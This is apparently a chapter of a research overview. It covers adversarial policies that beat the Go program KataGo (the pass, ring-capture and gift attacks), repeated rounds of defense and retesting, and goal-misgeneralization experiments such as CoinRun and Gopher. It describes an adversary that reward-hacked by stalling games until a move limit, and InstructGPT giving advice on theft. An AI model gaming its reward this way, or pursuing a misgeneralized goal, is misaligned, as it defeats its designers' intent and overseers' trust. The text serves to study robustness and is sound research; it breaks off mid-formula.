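This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it played on. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move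 away from losing by 86.

Without search, KataGo struggled even against much cruder play. A program that placed random stones around the edge won 45 percent of its games as White, usually because of the points White receives for moving second, and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either color, often by more than 50 points.

A little search stops the attack, because KataGo then checks what happens if its opponent also passes. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attack works up to around eight visits per move. At that setting, the adversary won 15 percent of games with the approximate model of its victim and 88 percent with the exact one. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, so this attack did not beat a superhuman player.

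### The objection about scoring rules

Many Go players were unimpressed. In the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use. One suggested that the researchers might as well declare that five stones in a row win. Another thought KataGo should be congratulated for playing the game humans care about.

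The researchers replied that KataGo had been trained under the rules they used. Its network takes the rules as an input, which they had set to these rules, and no other set of rules was more common in its training games. They had also turned off the optional features that make it pass more like a person. One commenter objected that KataGo's version of the rules removes some dead stones, which might have justified the pass. But it removes them only from areas whose surrounding stones would survive any number of enemy moves in a row, and KataGo's stones in the published games didn't meet that condition. The commenter withdrew the objection after checking the definition.

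KataGo's behavior also counts against the objection. With the same rules and weights, a little search was enough to make it stop passing. If it had been passing because it was playing to win under human rules, search would not have changed its move, so the network must have misjudged the position under the objective it was trained for.

One commenter accepted this but still saw no fault in KataGo, arguing that the policy head exists to suggest moves for the search, and that making it reliable in such strange positions could weaken it in ordinary ones. This is a fair defense of the program as people normally use it, but training the network to win under these rules still did not guarantee that it wouldn't lose a won game by passing.

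### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers next patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But when the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, a new adversary found a completely different weakness, which KataGo also has without the patch.

This attack depends on how players capture stones. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. An opponent who fills all the liberties captures the whole group. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can never fill both. When two groups without such spaces surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and a player who miscounts the liberties can lose the group.

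*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game, with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team. The adversary played White against KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

- By move 9, White had played so poorly that KataGo rated its own chance of winning above 90 percent. Pelrine agreed that Black had a large advantage.
- At move 20, White began a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards it was dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and left the center to Black.
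- At move 74, White began to use the "dead" stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounded the black stones around them. These had joined up into a ring, with White both inside and outside.
- Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.
- After move 189, nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

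KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes its estimate swings wildly near the end. In another game, with 4,096 visits, the estimate fell from 91 percent at move 248 to below 1 percent at move 250, was back above 99 percent at move 254, and changed direction several more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

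David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network may therefore pass a running total from stone to stone. Suppose twelve stones in a row have one liberty each. The total grows by one at each stone and stops at twelve. If the stones form a ring, the total can keep growing as it goes around, reaching 36 after three laps. The network then treats a group in serious danger as safe.

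To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70 percent confident that this is broadly what happens. His best evidence is that editing the position to break the ring often removes the misjudgment, even if the tactical situation stays the same. One objection was that this may not be the whole story, since KataGo handles other problems in which the stones it surrounds share its liberties. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because those problems don't involve a ring.

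Knowing that KataGo was trained to win would not lead anyone to suspect a weakness involving rings. Wu attributes the weakness to the type of network and to how rarely rings came up in training.

### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches against unpatched KataGo, which Wang and colleagues report.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
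|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people could use that much search anyway.

The games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack* lists sample games from the project, including adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points against KataGo with ten million visits, and losses by 127.5 and 282.5. To set up the trap, the adversary gives away most of the board, so it loses heavily if the ring escapes.

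Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent, won 94 percent of games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The full run involved fewer than 2 percent as many games as KataGo's own training, but it took this much computing power because the victim had to search deeply in the later games.

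More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The researchers took ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But the adversary learned to set deeper traps as its victims searched more. In lost games with 1,600 visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 8.4 moves in games with ten million visits. In five last-chance positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

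In one respect, better play made KataGo easier to attack. During training, the adversary's win rate rose against the latest network but fell against an early, much weaker one. A Go expert on the team studied the games and suspected that the weak network was no better at seeing the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. A stronger player makes fewer of these moves and so loses the accidental protection.

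### The adversary loses to beginners

Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, played the ring-capturing adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*. He also won both games against the passing adversary, each by more than 250 points. The team let the public play the ring-capturing adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

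The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played a person. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary already struggles against some other versions of KataGo.

No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. The adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and KataGo is itself over 600 points above the best human. The best human would therefore trail the adversary by more than 1,200 points and win fewer than one game in a thousand against it, yet a novice beat it in both of their games. Those losses also show that the researchers had not simply used 14 percent of KataGo's training compute to build a better Go program.

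### People copy the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. Pelrine captured the ring in the other game too, but lost because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won games in which the bot started with three, five and nine extra stones. A top professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

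*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how a human player can beat the program. The player builds a small group inside the program's area, with just enough space to survive, and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the program's stones and starts filling their liberties, even if the race looks hopeless. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending. The post says most readers probably couldn't do this themselves, because Pelrine's rank is roughly equivalent to international master in chess.

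Other players soon tried it. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on an online Go forum, someone describes capturing a large group from a KataGo bot and still losing because they were too far behind elsewhere on the board. Later in the thread, a player reports beating a bot limited to 50 playouts (roughly the same as visits) per move.

Pelrine had no access to the networks of the programs he played against, so keeping a program's weights secret wouldn't protect it from an attack developed on a program whose weights are public.

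The trained adversary also beat programs it had not trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Both programs were at settings that should be superhuman, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves. One of the researchers explained in the comments on the post that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250 players. The adversary is nowhere near that good, so even this low win rate points to a real flaw. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged them. According to *Vision transformer*, the attack also works on Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

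### Right about the aim, wrong about the result

Someone who knew KataGo's objective would have been right to expect it to try to win these games, but wrong to expect it to succeed. Nothing in these games suggests that KataGo stopped trying to win. Its search still favored moves with high estimated chances of winning, but the estimates were badly wrong. In eight of the ten test positions, more search corrected the estimate and KataGo switched to the winning move.

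The second prediction failed because it also depended on KataGo's skill in the positions that came up. KataGo was still choosing moves to win, but it misjudged those positions.

Whether the program lost because it misjudged the position or because it had learned the wrong goal makes little difference to someone who has bet on the result, but it matters for deciding what to do next. Extra search tends to help a program that has the right goal but misjudges positions, and it cut the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 percent. If a program had learned the wrong goal, extra search could make it better at achieving that goal.

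Experts disagreed about whether the attack's success should have been expected. The researchers say that most machine learning experts they consulted beforehand expected it to fail. When a critic from the field of multi-agent systems objected that the weakness of simple self-play was textbook material, the researchers agreed that specialists had little reason to be surprised. Both reactions are reasonable, because theory gave no guarantee that KataGo was safe but also didn't show where the weakness was or how hard it would be to find. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers know, anyone exploiting either flaw. In ordinary use, they had little reason to play badly on purpose for a hundred moves.

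### Whether to call these programs superhuman

The Financial Times presented Pelrine's success as a surprise reversal of AlphaGo's 2016 victory. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took it as a sign that "superhuman" intelligence isn't always what people think, even in a narrow domain. The post that gives the recipe makes a stronger claim in its title, that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

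One commenter objected that a computer deserved the credit, because a KataGo-style training process had found the strategy at great expense and a person had only carried it out. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. Pelrine had to understand a general idea and apply it to new positions, which is a large part of skill at Go.

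The commenter then imagined someone who could query a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times before playing him. If that person won, the commenter thought it would be debatable whether they had really beaten Carlsen. The author accepted that such preparation would reveal flaws in Carlsen's play, but expected only another top player to be able to exploit them. KataGo's flaw was so large that a program ranked as a beginner could exploit it.

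The commenter had also argued that the problem might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the argument after the researchers described the results against other programs.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" for two claims. The first is that KataGo beats the best human players in ordinary games, which is still true despite the attack. The second is that no human can beat it, which was false for the versions Pelrine played. The word is still useful for the first claim, as long as nobody treats that claim as evidence for the second.

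The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out that people learn during a match. A champion who lost two games to the same trick would start looking out for it, while JBXKata005 kept losing to it throughout a series of fifteen games.

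## Repairing the flaw and testing again

KataGo can't learn from its losses during a match, but its developers can retrain it afterward. If retraining could permanently remove a known flaw, a promise about KataGo's behavior that failed before the repair might hold after it.

### KataGo's first repair

David Wu began adding the ring-capturing attack to KataGo's training in December 2022. KataGo started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more rings that KataGo misjudged.

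The repair worked against the adversary that had prompted it. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against that adversary. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired network, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

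A developer who had only rerun the old attack would have declared the flaw fixed. Testing a repair properly requires training an attacker against the repaired program.

### Deciding what counts as robust

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did this for three defenses. Several of them had worked on the original attacks, and they presented the new results at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025. Since nobody can compute exploitability in Go, they set three goals that experiments can check:

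- **The program shouldn't lose through blunders that people would avoid.** Imagine an observer who knows exactly when the program is about to go wrong and hands those moves to a person of ordinary skill. If that person would consistently save the game, the program fails.
- **A winning attack should take a lot of computing power to train.** There is a natural ceiling on how much. Someone who repeats the program's own training gets an equal opponent, which wins half its games.
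- **More search should quickly correct the program's mistakes.**

These goals are much weaker than unbeatable play, but none of the defended programs met the first one. An amateur could stop the attacks almost every time. For example, a person facing the main ring attack on each defense could capture the adversary's group inside the ring before the adversary could capture the ring.

### Training on hand-made positions

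Tseng and colleagues first tested KataGo's own defense, using a network from December 2023 that had trained on ring positions for a year. They estimate that this network is superhuman with only 64 visits per move.

One new adversary beat KataGo without capturing a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid it because that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that should have died. It won 91 percent of games against KataGo with 512 visits, and its training used 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

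*Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered two stones at move 206, when giving them up was still harmless, and kept repeating the offer. At move 344, giving up two stones brought a large dead group back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

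Wu looked at the network's raw outputs and proposed an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The exact version of the repetition rule almost never affects the right move, and the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when Wu changed the rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule in such positions, even though one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

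Training the adversary also produced a small case of reward hacking. The adversary learned to prolong games until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that the adversary would stall in positions that looked won but weren't. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59 to 22 percent. They then penalized them more than any ordinary loss, which cut the share to zero.

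Ring attacks also still worked. After more training, a ring-capturing adversary won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 percent, and the gift attack failed in every one of more than 200 games at 512 visits.

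Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Training it took only 293 more GPU-days because they started from an adversary built to beat the May 2023 network.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the original attack, also learned the new ones. The larger ring worked on his third attempt, against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits per move. The other ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. It succeeded when he combined the final threat to the ring with a valuable capture elsewhere, which probably drew KataGo's search away from the danger. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo had a single visit.

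### Nine rounds of attack and defense

If a repair leaves room for another attack, developers could keep alternating between attack and repair until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved defender.

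Given 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It could generally beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely won every game, even against an opponent that plays terribly by normal standards.

The researchers trained a ninth adversary against the final defender. It won 59 percent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 512 in training. Like all its predecessors, it captured rings. The adversaries differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. One built a very large inner group, and the last tended to build a tiny diamond. A person would see these as the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest.

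Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. It led the defender to build a ring containing bamboo joints, a normally strong shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It then threatened to cut one of the joints, and the defender protected it instead of saving the ring. The other adversary began its games by passing several times and still won 91 percent at 512 visits, but only 5 percent at 4,096.

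The training also made the defender weaker in ordinary play, though it remained far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits per move, it lost 66 percent of its games against the undefended network it had started from.

### Replacing the network

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks like KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days.

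The program reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move. *Vision transformer* reports that the program also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notoriously complicated opening called the flying dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers corrected by adding positions from that opening to its training. The transformer program had not trained on those added positions.

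Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits. An adversary trained against the new program won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate that the program is superhuman. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The table compares the defenses. An attacker's cost includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

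| Defense | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
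| Nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is weak evidence that the defense succeeded, because the transformer was trained only briefly and most of the attacker's total compute went into training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, about 73 percent of the compute used to train the transformer.

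### Explaining why the flaw persists

Wu's original explanation was that a convolutional network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, which goes wrong when the stones form a ring. The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the cause, but it supports the idea that rings are the problem. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a position that Black should win, and the transformer program, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 percent, correctly favoring Black.

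Convolution may still contribute to the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 of the ring adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 23.91 percent against this mixed network and 70.44 percent against a purely convolutional one. That is a large improvement, but the games were fixed in advance, and KataGo's first repair also looked good against an old attack. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

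Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely one. If neither copy of a program tries to capture rings, neither learns to defend them. Their transformer became vulnerable to the ring attack early in training, and the vulnerability showed no sign of going away as the program got stronger.

Ju and colleagues' experiment complicates this explanation. They trained both of their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Perhaps the vulnerability arises because rings are rare in the training games, whoever plays them.

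Rarity isn't enough to explain the result of the nine-round experiment, because almost a fifth of the defender's games were against an opponent that specialized in rings. The defender learned to handle the rings it saw but not the next variation. Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* suggest why. Rings differ in their size, the size of any enclosed space (an eye) they contain, the number of liberties each group has, whether the group inside can survive, and much else. Just ten such features with two possibilities each would produce 1,024 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play supplies millions of examples of those, and too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

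In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that fails to carry over. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false and won't keep the group alive. But in a group that loops back on itself, two apparently false eyes can both be real. People also get this wrong at first. They usually understand it soon after someone explains it, but the network seems to need examples of every variation.

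### What the repairs gained

The defenses made KataGo harder to beat. The undefended network lost 82 percent of its games with a million visits per move, while the final defender in the nine-round experiment lost 42 percent with only 65,536 visits. Several attacks also became much less effective when the program searched more. The gift attack depends on a mistake that has consequences within two or three moves, so a moderate search can find them. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come many more moves before the capture.

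Defending against a fixed attack also takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the defender had learned nearly all it would learn after 14 GPU-days, while the adversary it faced had taken 2,223 to train.

This imbalance helps a developer only if the attacker has to start over after each repair. An attacker who keeps an old adversary can adapt it, which took 293 GPU-days for the larger ring. Even a fresh attack did not always take more compute against the final defender. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning over 60 percent of games after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended network. At higher visit counts, the defended program was clearly harder to attack.

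A stalled attack does not prove that a defender is safe at high visits. The bamboo-joint adversary stopped improving, and its results alone would have suggested that the final defender was safe with enough search. But the ninth adversary beat that defender in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict which training runs would suddenly improve like this.

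### Proposed ways forward

Since fixed attacks are easy to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different ones. The hard part is finding them. One proposal is latent adversarial training, which looks for disturbances to a network's internal activity that make it fail, so there is no need to train an opponent to play whole games. A complementary approach is to find training methods that generalize better, so that a program trained against a few rings can handle the rest. This would address the failure more directly, but nobody has shown how to do it for Go.

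They also suggest training methods that aim at equilibrium, such as PSRO and DeepNash, which might discover ring attacks and teach the program to defend against them without anyone pointing them out. Another option is to let the program keep learning while someone attacks it. The attacker could then no longer study a fixed opponent, but the program's behavior would keep changing, so any test of it would soon be out of date.

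### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many variations to cover with examples and some combination can always defeat the network.

KataGo has become considerably stronger since Tseng and colleagues tested it. Its training website announced a very strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which the site now rates as its strongest. The project has since released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

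No one appears to have published a test of any of these newer networks against an adversary trained to beat them. The website's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which might all share the same weakness. A transformer program has already lost to the ring attack, so the switch to transformers is no reason to assume the flaw is gone. But that program was small, and its training was brief and included no practice on ring positions, so we can't tell from its losses how often the new networks would lose.

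## Finding out which goal the agent learned

KataGo was still trying to win when it lost to the ring attack. Other agents fail in the opposite way, keeping their skills in unfamiliar situations but using them to pursue something other than their training objective. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

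### Skill and goal can fail separately

| | Goal kept | Goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill kept | The agent does what its designers intended | The CoinRun agent, trained to collect a coin, skillfully runs past it to the end of the level |
| Skill lost | KataGo looks for winning moves but misjudges a ring of stones | The agent does nothing coherent, so its behavior reveals no goal |

KataGo's place in the table is open to dispute, but evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that it had the right goal and misjudged decisive positions. They found that with more search it judged those positions more accurately and lost less often. KataGo could instead be described as skillfully pursuing a high rating from its value head, which usually goes along with winning but doesn't when a large ring is in danger. That description would put it beside the CoinRun agent.

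### A coin that is always in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) reported the first experiments that produced this failure on purpose. The experiments used Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In CoinRun, one of these games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

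In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct in every training level, but running to the right had always led to the coin.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports results for a series of agents trained with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of training levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

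In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their original agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco's team found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. Shah's team also found that training agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for them to collect coins anywhere in the level.

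Several descriptions, such as "move right" and "go to the wall", fit what the original agent had learned. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept moving to the right.

The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence barely changed its estimates. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxy goals, and neither was the coin. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

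### Corners, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in two maze tasks. In one, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably held the cheese.

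In the other maze task, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem, so the mouse could match either the old target's shape or its color. It went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the training objective makes this wrong, because no training maze had required a choice between shape and color. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the designer meant "collect lines" or "collect yellow things".

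In the third task, each key opened one chest, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect them all. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

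The coin-runner's right-hand wall only happened to be near the reward, but a key helps the agent get the reward. Agents can therefore also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal, and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful.

### Defining a misgeneralized goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behavior in new situations. The first is that the agent is pursuing an objective. They take the probability of the observed moves under each of many possible objectives and average these probabilities, giving more weight to objectives that seemed more plausible beforehand. The second is that the agent follows fixed rules of action with no objective behind them, and they average over possible rules in the same way. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the first explanation makes its behavior more likely than the second does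 and the agent earns little of the intended reward.

This definition was tested on a small grid. One policy always went to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave it a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved randomly when off it, and the method gave it a probability of about 7 percent.

The grid was small enough to list every possible objective. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in a realistic environment it is hard to say beforehand which objectives are plausible, and that the calculation quickly becomes too large. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low reward. This matters for the agent that collected too many keys, because it often opened the chests in the end and only lost time. A behavioral guarantee needs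 to state how large a shortfall in reward would violate it.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They require that the system could still do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training, but that its behavior fits some other goal. This excludes cases in which the system has lost the ability to do the task.

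### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often visited the spheres too, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The agent could also remember the order after the partner left.

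The researchers tested the agent by replacing its partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still pursued the goal of following its partner and lost more and more reward, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to stop. It did far worse than an agent moving at random because it was skillful enough to reach one wrong sphere after another. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the same network lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map.

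Most published examples come from environments that researchers designed to cause the failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that this one came instead from earlier work on how agents learn from one another.

An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, which almost always ended while monsters were still around. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had practiced with the monsters gone, and they didn't do this.

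Their language-model case used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten example dialogues in which a user asks the model to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, and the model asks for both their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question first".

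Another case shows how hard it can be to tell a misgeneralized goal from a flawed objective. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and then treated harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. If so, the model was doing what its reward favored. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Answering it would require examining the ratings as well as the model's behavior.

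### Why a correct objective is not enough

Even a reward that is correct in every situation can shape an agent only through the situations that come up in training. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. Her score for a flight is minus its cost, minus 5 for each stop and minus 3 if it is at night. The assistant learns a formula that *adds* the cost, subtracts 5 for each stop and adds 2 if the flight is at night. Here is one of the two choices it learned from.

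| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both formulas pick flight A. They also agree on the other choice, because there too only one flight was nonstop. Now suppose the assistant must choose between two nonstop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 9. Alice's scores are −4 and −12, and the assistant's are 4 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight.

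Showing the assistant a million copies of the same two choices would not help, since both formulas give the right answer every time. More generally, if two goals lead to the same actions on every training level, an agent earns the same reward with either goal, so no number of those levels can reveal which one it learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, a training process that may produce any capable agent with the best training score may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof does not show that this is likely.

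Training can favor one of two such goals even when both earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized system that switches between several fixed policies, with training changing only how often it uses each one. The paper proves that among policies tied for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead, because the system uses it more often and so training reinforces it more often. A slight initial tendency to run right can therefore grow even though going for the coin would earn just as much.

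If the two goals differ on a share *a* of training levels, and the wrong one costs L on each of those levels, then its average loss per level is

a × L

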